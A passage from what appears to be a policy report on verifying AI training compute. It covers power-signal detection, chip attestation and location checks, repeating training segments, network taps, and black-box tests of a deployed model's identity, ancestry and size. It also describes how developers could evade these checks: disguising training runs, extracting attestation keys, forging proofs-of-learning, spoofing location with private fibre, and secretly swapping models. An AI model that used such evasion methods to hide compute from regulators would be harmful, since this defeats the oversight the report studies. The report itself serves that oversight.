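A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window would produce about three false alarms a day at a data centre doing no training, because a day has 288 such windows. At that rate, a regulator watching the 86 sites that Epoch AI tracks would get about 250 a day. The 3% rate for the chips' own readings applies to each half-minute, so a single chip doing no training would set off nearly 90 false alarms a day.

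The regulator would miss less disguised training by combining the evidence from many windows and applying a strict threshold to the total than by setting a stricter threshold for each window. Kimpson and colleagues compare each window with 5,000 simulated windows from an honest data centre and calculate p, roughly the share of those that look at least as suspicious. They give the window a score of 1/(2√p). A typical honest window, with p = 0.5, scores about 0.7, while one that looks more suspicious than 99% of honest windows scores 5. They multiply the scores and raise an alarm when the product passes 1,000.

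Five odd windows in a row that each score 5 would set off this alarm, because they would raise the product from 1 to 3,125, past the threshold of 1,000. One such window would not be enough. If an honest site's windows are independent, the chance that its product passes 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the verifier watches. In the simulation, 3 of 2,000 honest sites set off an alarm within a day. A regulator that restarted the test every day at 86 sites could expect a false alarm about every 12 days, which it could investigate.

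The strongest disguise that Kimpson and colleagues found hid training in 73% of five-minute windows. The combined test still caught 44% of runs disguised this way within an hour and 87% within a day. Nearly all of the remaining 13% would have gone undetected however long the verifier watched, because their windows looked too much like inference. Longer observation helps only if the disguised windows look more suspicious, on average, than windows of real inference.

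The guarantee also fails if an honest site has equipment that runs on a regular cycle, since that could set off an alarm every day. The verifier would have to study each site and learn to recognise such equipment. As in the earlier example with 1,000 developers, how much the regulator should trust an alarm depends on how common violations are.

### What it costs to hide

Disguises make training less efficient. Those that Gargiulo and Kulp tested cut training speed by 28% to 69%, so a run could take more than three times as long. The two strongest disguises in the simulated building didn't slow the chips down, but they made training less effective. In experiments with a very small language model, Kimpson and colleagues found that a developer using them would need 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model. When they tuned the training settings to suit the disguise that needed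 less extra compute, it still needed 81% more. Nobody knows whether these figures would be the same for a frontier model.

In the compute accounting example, the developer had 30.7 million unexplained chip-hours, enough for a hidden run of 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If disguising the run took 93% more compute, the hidden model would be only as good as one trained openly with 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it took 267% more, the model would be only as good as one trained openly with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Both figures are above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Disguise would therefore make the hidden model worse, but it wouldn't stop a developer with this many spare chips. It would be a bigger obstacle for a developer with few unexplained chip-hours.

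### What the signal cannot show

None of these measurements can show which model the chips are training, what data they are using, or what the model is for. A developer permitted to train one model could train a different one on the same chips, and the power use might look the same. The measurements are most useful when the developer has declared that a group of chips does no training.

Even then, an alarm doesn't prove that training took place. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five kinds of non-training work with a regular cycle, including inference requests that arrived in regular bursts. Their classifiers labelled each kind as training at least 97% of the time. An alarm is a reason to ask for logs or visit the site, and signed reports from the chips could then help show what they were running. None of the three studies reported tests on reinforcement learning, in which chips may spend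 more time generating answers than training on them, so a detector might mistake much of that work for ordinary inference.

Power use is also a poor measure of hidden computing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that the energy an Nvidia A100 chip needed for one operation varied about 25-fold, depending on the numbers' precision and values. A developer can therefore save energy on its declared work and use it for hidden work. In one experiment, the hidden work came to 41% of the chip's capacity, and total energy use was the same as in a run without hidden work. In theory, the hidden work could reach 116%, because it can use less precise numbers, which the chip processes faster.

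The theoretical limit falls to 5.9% if the verifier can repeat the declared work on its own chips, knows how fast the developer's chips were running, and can rule out the least demanding kinds of hidden work. No verifier can yet check that speed reliably. If the same percentages applied to the developer with 20,000 chips for 90 days, 5.9% would be about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the EU's threshold. The 41% from the experiment would be 6.4 × 10²⁵, more than six times the threshold.

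## Hardware attestation and re-running parts of a training run

Attestation can show which software a chip is running, which power readings can't. The chip signs a statement about its software with a secret key that the chip's owner should not be able to read. A verifier can also check a declared training run by repeating small parts of it and comparing the results with the developer's records.

### How a chip signs a report

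Hardware attestation begins in the factory, where the manufacturer puts a secret key into the chip and certifies a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check that a signature came from that chip, because only the secret key can produce it.

When the chip starts up, a small program that the owner can't change computes a hash of the software that is about to run. The chip stores the hash where later programs can't overwrite it.

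The verifier then sends the chip a random number. The chip puts this number and the stored hash into a report and signs it. Because the number is new each time, the developer can't reuse an old report. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved values. A match shows that the approved software started on that chip.

Cloud companies already sell a service based on this, called confidential computing. The chip shields a customer's data and programs from whoever owns the machine, and the customer can use attestation to check that this protection is on. A regulator would use the same feature to get trustworthy evidence from machines the developer controls.

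Those statements cover very little. Suppose 49,000 of the 50,000 chips in the earlier example report that they are running approved software. The verifier learns nothing about the other 1,000, or about chips it doesn't know exist, so it still needs a chip registry. It also doesn't learn whether the developer obeyed the law, because developers can use the same software to train both permitted and forbidden models.

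The record-keeping chips that Yonadav Shavit proposes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* could avoid the last problem. The regulator would approve only firmware (a chip's built-in control software) that keeps these records, and attestation would show that record-keeping was on. The chip would have to refuse older firmware that doesn't keep records. It would also have to report which firmware it is running well before any inspection, or the developer could install the approved version just before the inspection.

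The regulator also has to trust the chip's maker, which could sign firmware that contains a secret way to switch the recorder off. This may be acceptable if Nvidia makes the chip and another company trains the model. But Google designs many of the AI chips it uses, so a regulator checking Google's training runs would be relying on the company it was checking.

### When the owner can open the machine

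In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a server can defeat confidential computing on widely used processors. A developer that owns its servers has that access for as long as it likes. If it extracted a chip's secret key, it could sign false reports on another machine. A developer that rents chips would need the cloud company's help or access to the company's buildings.

Shavit had already assumed that attestation would fail against a determined owner, which is why inspectors would examine their sample of chips in person. They would check each chip's serial number, read its records and look for damage. Most physical attacks damage a chip in ways that are very hard to hide, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging. A developer that didn't want inspectors in its data centre could remove the parts that store sensitive data and send the servers to a neutral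 site.

Another response is to identify each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of the key, because a developer can't copy the fingerprint out of the chip. Tee and Happel tested this approach in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. Their proof of concept recognised previously fingerprinted chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. Accuracy may be lower in a data centre with 100,000 chips of the same model, where many more pairs could have similar fingerprints.

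### Locating a chip by signal delay

Attestation can also help show where a chip is. A "landmark", a server in a known place, sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal covered at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the landmark. Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, so the limit there is roughly 1,000 kilometres.

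The owner can delay the reply, but this only makes the chip look further away. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, officials could use the method to confirm that a chip sold to a buyer in Malaysia is not much further away, and researchers have demonstrated it on Nvidia's H100 chips.

Narrowing the location further means guessing how fast the signals travelled. Internet traffic rarely follows a straight line and often waits at junctions, so a verifier might assume that signals travel only 100 kilometres per millisecond. It would then place a chip with a 10-millisecond round trip 500 kilometres away. An owner with "dark fibre", a private cable without the usual detours and congestion, could get the same time from almost 1,000 kilometres away. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* acknowledges this weakness but predicts that the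 checks would still deter most cheats. It puts their accuracy at 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the method. GPS is accurate to within a few metres in good conditions, but a cheat can fake its signals for about $200.

The checks appear to be cheap. IAPS estimates that a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. However, CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends signal checks run by an independent body, with physical inspections to follow up leads.

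A location check does not show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might be serving an American company's customers in the region or belong to a cluster controlled by a middleman with ties to China. If Moonshot did use restricted chips in Thailand, as the White House's Kratsios alleged, a location check might have confirmed that the chips were there, but a regulator would still have needed the data centre's customer records to learn that Moonshot was renting them.

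A smuggler can also disconnect a chip from the internet. The lack of response would not reveal where the chip had gone, but it would give inspectors a reason to visit the address where the chip should be.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tool

The US Congress may soon require some form of tracking for exported AI chips. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS* (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga). On December 3, Senator Tim Scott agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, the last approval it needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Act was not yet law on December 4, but it has a good chance of becoming law because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

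The Act may require less tracking than its supporters suggest. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as measures the Commerce Department could require. A legal attestation is a company's formal statement and involves no cryptography. If the department accepted such statements, the Act would add little more than another declaration. The Congressional Budget Office expects the work to need only ten more officials and cost $12 million by 2031.

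In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the Act, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays the interview, adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

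Nvidia's products support Foster's account. In December 2025, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) described optional software that used the chips' confidential computing features to indicate which country they were in. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that the tool is free and monitors more than 100,000 chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that it uses readings from the servers as well as signal delays.

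This is the largest working example of location checks on AI chips, but it is still small. Megaspeed, the company whose chips Nvidia could not fully account for, had alone imported at least 136,000. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. It also relays reports that the tool's signed statements work only on Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. It adds that CSET puts the accuracy of signal checks at about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart.

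The requirement also leaves out American cloud companies, from which OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips. It may help the United States catch smugglers, but it would do little for a regulator that suspected either developer of an undeclared training run.

### Repeating part of a training run

The verifier can find out what a declared run did by repeating some of it. Jia and colleagues proposed this method, called "proof-of-learning", in 2021 so that developers could prove they had trained a model themselves. Shavit adapted it for regulators.

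The developer keeps what Shavit calls a training transcript. It contains the run's settings, the training data in the order it was used, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The settings include the random seed, a number that fixes every "random" choice the software makes. The developer sends the verifier only a hash of each file, which lets the verifier detect any later change.

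The verifier waits until then to choose some segments at random, each running from one checkpoint to the next. The developer supplies the first checkpoint and the data for each chosen segment. The verifier checks these files against the hashes, repeats the training and compares the result with the second checkpoint.

If 5% of the segments are false, each check has a 95% chance of picking a true one. The chance that 60 checks all miss the false segments is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so 60 checks catch at least one false segment about 95% of the time.

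Re-running a sample of segments can take little computation. The declared run in the first example took 4.8 million chip-hours. If the developer divided it into 10,000 segments, repeating 60 of them would take 28,800 chip-hours, or 120 chips for ten days. With only 1,000 segments, the same 60 checks would take ten times as many chip-hours. But shorter segments need more storage. The weights of a model with 100 billion parameters take up about 200 gigabytes, so 10,000 copies would fill 2,000 terabytes, and the developer would have to save some other data with each copy to restart training.

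Random checks are much worse at catching small lies. If only 10 of the 10,000 segments are false, 60 checks have about a 6% chance of finding one, and the verifier would have to repeat about 2,600 segments to reach 95%. A developer could exploit this to hide a short period of training on forbidden data.

Repeating segments also can't reveal a run that the developer never declared. Shavit's recording firmware is meant to detect such runs. At random moments, it would briefly freeze the chip and save a hash of the weights in its memory. The developer would later have to explain each hash with a transcript of a training run. Two different training runs are extremely unlikely to produce the same weights, so a hash that matches no transcript would mean the chip had done undeclared work.

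Suppose the law limits training runs to 10²⁵ operations, and a developer with 100,000 H100 chips spends a year secretly extending a run from that limit to double it. The extra training would occupy about 314 chips at full speed, or 0.3% of the developer's chips. If each chip saves a hash every ten days on average, a chip used in the run has a 95% chance of holding at least one from the past month. Inspecting about 770 randomly chosen chips over the year would give a 90% chance of catching the developer. In 2023 Shavit estimated that checking a world stock of 10 million faster chips this way would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA had in 2021. More chips would need proportionately more inspectors.

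The firmware would not cover every chip. Researchers also use AI chips for work such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way for the firmware to detect AI training. Until someone finds one, the regulator would have to exempt some chips, but it could monitor them by measuring their power use. Many chips already sold also lack the necessary security features.

### Rounding errors and forged transcripts

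An honest developer's checkpoints may not match the verifier's exactly, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. AI chips add enormous quantities of numbers, and the order can vary from one run to the next or from one type of chip to another. These small differences grow as training goes on.

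The verifier therefore has to accept a result that is close enough, which a forger can exploit. In 2022 Zhang and colleagues constructed false proofs-of-learning with far less computing than real training. The next year Fang and colleagues, who included some of the method's inventors, published further attacks under the title *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*.

Researchers have since proposed repairs to proof-of-learning. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) used the fact that a model does slightly better on text it has just trained on. If a checkpoint shows no such improvement on the data the developer listed for that segment of training, the developer probably used other data. They also had the developer commit to the random order of the data beforehand, which makes it harder to choose data that fit a forgery. Their tests caught every attack known at the time, although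 this doesn't rule out better ones.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) proposed a method in which the developer calculates with extra precision and records which way it rounded the doubtful cases, so that the verifier can round them the same way. They reproduced training exactly on three types of Nvidia chip. Because the results match exactly, the verifier doesn't have to allow a margin of error that a forger could exploit. But their largest model had 117 million parameters, about 1/850 as many as the model in the example, and the extra precision makes training slower.

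### Checking without trusting the developer's chips

A verifier that doesn't trust the developer's chips can monitor the data passing through the cables between them. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes such a system for agreements between rival states. Network taps copy the data passing between the servers and give the verifier signed hashes of it, while the developer stores the data itself. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the developer has to enter the matching data into a sealed set of computers. These repeat the work and release only the answer to a question both sides agreed on beforehand, such as whether the developer used an approved model.

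Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Cankaya also wants it to be possible to build the system from existing parts and install it within weeks or months. Cankaya published the design to invite criticism, and nobody has shown that a complete system would meet these targets. The system also depends on guards, cameras and inspections, because a developer could lay a cable that bypasses the taps.

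The computers that repeat the work form a trusted cluster, a small, isolated group of machines that both sides have reason to trust. Rival states may not agree on any one manufacturer, so Cankaya proposes running the same calculation on machines from different suppliers and comparing the results. A national regulator could do something simpler, such as buying its own chips and keeping them in a locked room at the developer's site.

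Another proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip in a tamper-resistant case and monitors the data going in and out. It could record the chip's work and also block work that breaks a rule, which would give the regulator more power than a tap. But someone would have to fit one to every chip or server, and both sides would have to trust the device.

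A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. It lets a developer prove that it carried out a calculation correctly, for example that certain training data led to certain weights, without revealing the data or the weights. In 2023 Shavit rejected such methods for large training runs because they needed far too much computing power. Cankaya still treats them as a fallback if they mature.

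| Method | Cost | Readiness in late 2026 | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation by the AI chip | Low if the chip supports it | In commercial use, but without Shavit's recorder | The chip's maker, and that nobody has extracted the key |
| Network taps | Target of under 10% of the hardware's price | Designs and components | That guards and inspectors would find a hidden cable |
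| FlexHEG | A new device for each chip or server | Early development | The device's maker and its protective case |
| Trusted cluster | Depends on how much work it repeats | Possible with existing chips | The cluster's own machines and their isolation |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Far more computing than the work itself | Too slow for the largest models | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof |

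A trusted cluster is probably the best starting point for a national regulator, because it can use ordinary chips and repeat parts of a declared run without new firmware. The regulator would need taps or recording firmware to find undeclared work on chips it knows about. None of these methods, including zero-knowledge proofs, would reveal a cluster that the regulator didn't know about.

All of these systems will sometimes raise false alarms. Cankaya mentions that a cosmic ray can flip a single bit in memory, which is enough to change a hash. If the verifier treats every mismatch as cheating, it will accuse honest developers, but if it excuses them all, a dishonest developer can blame faulty equipment. Cankaya therefore suggests that both sides test the system for typical errors and agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch, with the developer disclosing more at each stage.

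### Trade secrets, surveillance and remote control

Repeating a segment requires the model's weights and training data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. In Cankaya's design, this material never leaves the developer's building, and the developer gets a copy of everything the taps send out so it can check for leaks. These protections are serious, but a developer could reasonably refuse until independent experts had tried and failed to break them. After that, the regulator could infer more from a refusal.

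Location checks raise fewer problems of this kind, since a chip's position in a data centre reveals little about anyone's private life. IAPS stresses that the checks let owners make verifiable claims and would not let officials monitor chips on their own initiative. This is less reassuring once a law or a supplier makes the checks compulsory. Foreign cloud companies that use Nvidia's tool may have to show its data to American auditors, and Nvidia has not said whether the US government will get the data in other ways.

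Network taps could be far more intrusive, because they can capture what customers ask a model and what it answers. Cankaya lists detecting forbidden uses, such as fraud, as a possible goal, and a government could add its critics' activities to the forbidden uses. A regulator that only wants to verify training could limit this risk by tapping only the clusters a developer uses for training, but the developer could then hide a training run on chips it says are serving customers.

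Nvidia's main public objection concerns remote control. In August 2025 it wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors," because hackers could exploit them, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reports. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, replies that a signal check is not a backdoor and that the Act forbids kill switches. It is right about the signal check, since a chip can answer a message without letting anyone control it. But it overstates the clause it quotes, which only prevents the Act from being read as requiring a kill switch. A chipmaker could still add one, and a later law could require it. Nvidia's concern is reasonable, since IAPS itself describes chips that would slow down or stop working if their location could not be verified. However, it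 is an argument against that further step, not against measuring a delay.

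## What a deployed model's answers reveal about its identity, size and training data

Once a developer puts a model on the market, a regulator needs only an account to study it by asking it questions. The answers may show whether the model is the one the developer declared, whether the developer built it from another model, roughly how large it is, and some of what went into its training data. By contrast, network taps, attestation and repeated training runs all need access to the developer's chips or files.

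A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers, so most tests look for patterns across many of them. Some APIs also return the probabilities of the likeliest tokens, which contain more information than the text alone. In March 2025 OpenAI returned the top 20 and Anthropic returned none, as Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) recorded in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*

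### Is it the declared model?

Suppose the European Commission evaluates a model on the developer's servers and is satisfied with the results. The developer could still give customers something else, such as a smaller model or a quantised copy, which stores the weights as less precise numbers and costs less to run.

In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a way to check whether companies that sell access to Meta's Llama models were running the weights Meta had published. Their main test used 25 prompts, each the start of a Wikipedia passage. They sent each prompt about ten times to the company's service and ten times to a reference copy running Meta's weights.

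They then compared pairs of answers to the same prompt and counted the positions at which both had the same character. The test combines three averages:

difference = average match within the reference answers + average match within the service's answers − 2 × average match between the two sets

If one model produced both sets, the three averages are about equal and the difference is close to zero. Suppose two reference answers match at 120 positions on average, two of the service's answers match at 140, and a reference answer and a service answer match at 100. The difference is then 120 + 140 − (2 × 100), or 60.

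To test whether chance could explain a difference of 60, the auditor can pool all the answers, repeatedly split them at random into two groups and recalculate the difference each time. If only 2 of 1,000 random splits give a difference of 60 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

In trials on models the researchers had altered, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% at a 5% false-alarm rate. Those trials compared tokens, which makes detection easier than comparing characters. When comparing characters, the test still detected every switch to an unrelated model, but it detected some switches between Llama models only about three-quarters of the time.

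Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies in the summer of 2024, and 11 of them differed from Meta's weights. Each audit cost less than $1. Only two of the companies had disclosed changes that could affect the answers. One service from Perplexity was about as far from Meta's model as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, was. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, which passed every test. The paper discloses this.)

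A failed test doesn't show why the answers differ. The company may have quantised the model, added a hidden watermark to its output or made a programming mistake. The test also needs reference answers, which are easy to get for a model with published weights but not for a closed one. The Commission could collect them during its own evaluation and compare them with the answers customers get.

Small changes are harder to catch. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell quantised models from the originals by their text, but accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. Gao and colleagues' test also did poorly on some quantised models. A regulator can probably tolerate some of these misses, because a quantised copy keeps most of the original's abilities, although quantisation may affect its safety. A bigger problem is that a dishonest company can send only some requests to the cheaper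 model, which makes the difference harder to detect.

Unofficial resellers offer access to models in countries where the developers don't sell them, and some appear to substitute other models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested three resellers that claimed to provide models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Of the 24 model services they checked, eleven failed an identity test and three more gave answers noticeably unlike the official model's. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. These results concern three resellers, not developers, but they show that customers can use the wrong model without noticing.

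### Long conversations mislead the tests

Most of these tests start a fresh conversation for each question. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) found that they can fail in long conversations, because a model that takes over a conversation from another model starts to imitate the earlier model's style. A classifier flagged 97% of DeepSeek's replies as not written by Claude Sonnet when DeepSeek had written the whole conversation, but only 72% when DeepSeek took over from Sonnet halfway through. For Claude Haiku, a cheaper model from the same company as Sonnet, detection fell from 87% to 54%.

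A test can also wrongly reject an honest service, because a model's answers change over a long conversation and stop matching references from fresh ones. When asked for a random digit, Google's Gemma model answered 3 in 94% of fresh conversations but 7 in 77% of long ones. When Tian ran Gao and colleagues' test on nine models, comparing long conversations with references from fresh ones, it wrongly rejected each model at least 55% of the time.

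Tian sends the same conversation to the official model several times and checks whether the suspect reply stands out. With four official replies, an honest service's reply has a one-in-five chance of ranking as the least typical of the five, so Tian combines the ranks from several turns. After four turns, the test caught 81% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest sessions. It needed 16 official replies, which cost about $0.45 for Sonnet.

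A regulator can't reliably identify a model by asking its name. In Tian's tests, DeepSeek's model called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations. A company can also add a system prompt, a hidden instruction that comes before the user's question, telling the model to claim any name the company chooses.

### Was it built from another model?

A model's ancestry matters to a regulator partly because the EU's threshold applies to all the compute that went into the model. If a developer starts from someone else's weights, that developer's logs will show only the last part of the training. Ancestry tests look for response patterns that a model inherits from its source and that an unrelated model would be unlikely to share.

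One test of whether a suspect model derives from a source model uses choices on which the source is almost undecided. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) pick two words at random and adjust a prompt until the source model only slightly prefers the first. An unrelated model would share that preference only by chance. They make about 300 such prompts and count how many of the source's preferences the suspect model shares. They set the threshold for a match by measuring how often models known to be unrelated agree with the source.

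The tester needs the source model's weights to create the prompts, but needs only text from the suspect model. The tester sends each prompt 100 times to see which word is more common in the answers, so a full test requires 30,000 short answers, which took about 28 minutes on the researchers' hardware. On about 700 modified versions of five models, the text-only test detected 81% to 98% of descendants and wrongly flagged at most 1.5% of unrelated models. Most of the descendants it missed had become much worse at standard benchmarks after further training.

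*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions to test whether one model descends from another. It selects questions that the source model confidently gets wrong, whatever order the options are in, and on which an unrelated model rarely picks the same wrong option. In one example with 40 such questions, a descendant of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B matched its source's answers on 39. An unrelated model matched them on 10, the number expected from random guessing among four options.

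Across 770 pairs of models, *Stemma*'s method detected 87.8% of related pairs at a 1% false-alarm rate, while Hu and colleagues' method detected only 7%. Much of the gap arose because many suspect models received the questions in a chat format and the source models did not. When every model received plain text, the best of the older methods detected 82%, compared with 90% for *Stemma*'s. Detection rates reported by a method's inventors may therefore be too optimistic for a regulator testing models in unfamiliar settings.

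A regulator that doesn't know which source to suspect has to compare a model with many candidates, and at a 1% false-alarm rate it should expect one false match for every 100 unrelated models. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that instead builds a list of likely ancestors. It finds the candidate closest to the suspect model, adds it to the list if chance is unlikely to explain the similarity, and repeats the process with the remaining candidates. In tests with 50 candidates, including two real ancestors, the list contained both ancestors 96% of the time and had 2.1 names on average. The tests covered only models of up to 3 billion parameters, and the method can't find an ancestor that isn't among the candidates.

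### Shared data or shared weights?

Two models can be alike because their developers used the same training data. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared the words to which 32 models gave the highest probability after 250 prompts. Models trained separately on identical data had an average similarity of 0.48, while fine-tuned models and their sources averaged 0.39. After a correction for shared vocabulary, the figures were 0.35 and 0.33. For five models whose source was public, the true source was always one of the two closest matches, but it was the closest for only one model. This kind of similarity can help identify a model's family, but a regulator shouldn't treat it as proof of copying.

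*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this confusion by using the order of the training data. Developers usually shuffle their data, and a model memorizes text from late in training slightly better than text from early in training. The tester measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each of a sample of the source model's training documents, then checks whether the later ones get higher probabilities. An independently trained model should show no such pattern, even if its developer used the same documents, because the source model's training order was random.

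For all but about six of more than 40 fine-tuned models, the chance of seeing such a strong pattern in an unrelated model was at most 1 in 100 million. This is the firmest of the ancestry tests because the tester knows how the source's developer shuffled the data and can therefore calculate that chance exactly. But the tester needs the source's training data in order and the suspect's token probabilities. If it has only text from the suspect, it needs several hundred thousand tokens, or a few hundred if it can retrain the last part of the source model on reshuffled data. The transcripts that Shavit proposed for checking training runs would record the data's order, so a regulator that required them could also run this test.

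Outsiders who have only the text two models produce can look for signs that the models are related by comparing their rare mistakes. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asks obscure factual questions and examines those that both models get wrong. Independent models seldom invent the same wrong answer, and the typical rate for models from different companies is zero. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer to 56% of these questions. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did so for 89%, which fits Anthropic's description of 4.1 as an update of Opus 4, though the 89% is based on only nine questions.

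| | Hu and colleagues | *Stemma* | Kuditipudi and colleagues | Li |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Preferences between random words | Confident wrong answers | Memory of training order | Identical rare mistakes |
| Detection | 81–98% with text only | 87.8% | All but about six of more than 40 models | No reliable rate yet |
| False alarms | At most 1.5% | 1% | Known exactly | No reliable rate yet |
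| Needed from the source | Weights | Token probabilities | Ordered training data | Text |
| Needed from the suspect | Text | Text | Token probabilities, or more text | Text |

### Accusations and admissions

In 2024, shared mistakes helped to show that Llama 3-V, a model that could answer questions about images, was copied from another model. Three developers, two of them Stanford students, had released it. A Chinese team from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest, which had built the other model, noticed that Llama 3-V could read characters from ancient bamboo slips. The team had scanned and labelled those characters for its own model and had not published the data. Llama 3-V also made the same mistakes as the team's model, and its code was very similar. Two of Llama 3-V's developers apologised, and the group withdrew the model.

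Larger companies have admitted less. In 2025 anonymous analysts argued that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen, citing similar patterns in the two models' published weights. Huawei denied it. The same year, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later wrote that it had not done so deliberately, but that some web pages it trained on contained answers generated by OpenAI's models.

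DeepSeek's explanation is hard to test from outside. A model that calls itself ChatGPT may have learned to do so from answers obtained through OpenAI's API or from web pages that contain ChatGPT's answers. Li found a similar ambiguity in Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, which gave the same wrong answers as models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba at rates of 36% to 50%. It is unlikely to be derived from all four, and Li suggests that Baidu trained it on a mixture of text from other models.

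Li also found that GPT-5 and xAI's Grok-4 gave the same wrong answer to about 8 of 21 questions, and that GPT-5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 did so for about 7 of 22. These are leads, but Li doesn't treat either as proof. Li compared about 14,000 pairs of models from different companies, so if even one unrelated pair in 1,000 looked this similar by chance, the search would find about 14 such pairs.

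The company whose model was copied may have better evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic used its records of who had sent which requests to accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts. A regulator could ask for such records and check them against payments and internet addresses.

### How large is it?

Training compute is roughly six times the active parameters times the training tokens, so a reliable estimate of a model's size would help a regulator check a declared compute figure. Developers of closed models rarely publish their models' size.

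Li estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it knows. A model can work out the answer to a logic puzzle, but it has to store a fact like the date a small museum opened. Research suggests that models can store about two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model that knows more rare facts needs more parameters.

Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty. Many of the hardest ask for the founding year of a little-known place or the research field of a rarely cited computer scientist. A model's score is its share of correct answers, averaged over the seven levels. Li tested 93 models whose size was public, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and found that the score rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. Li uses this relationship to estimate a closed model's size from its score.

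Because the score rises slowly with model size, small errors in the score cause large errors in the size estimate. One extra percentage point adds about 16% to the estimate. In tests on models of known size, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the true size. The 90% interval extends by a factor of about 3.2 in each direction, so Li's estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Estimates above 1 trillion are even less certain, because only two of the models of known size were that large. Li acknowledges that estimates based on a model's price and speed can be more precise, but they depend on guesses about the developer's hardware.

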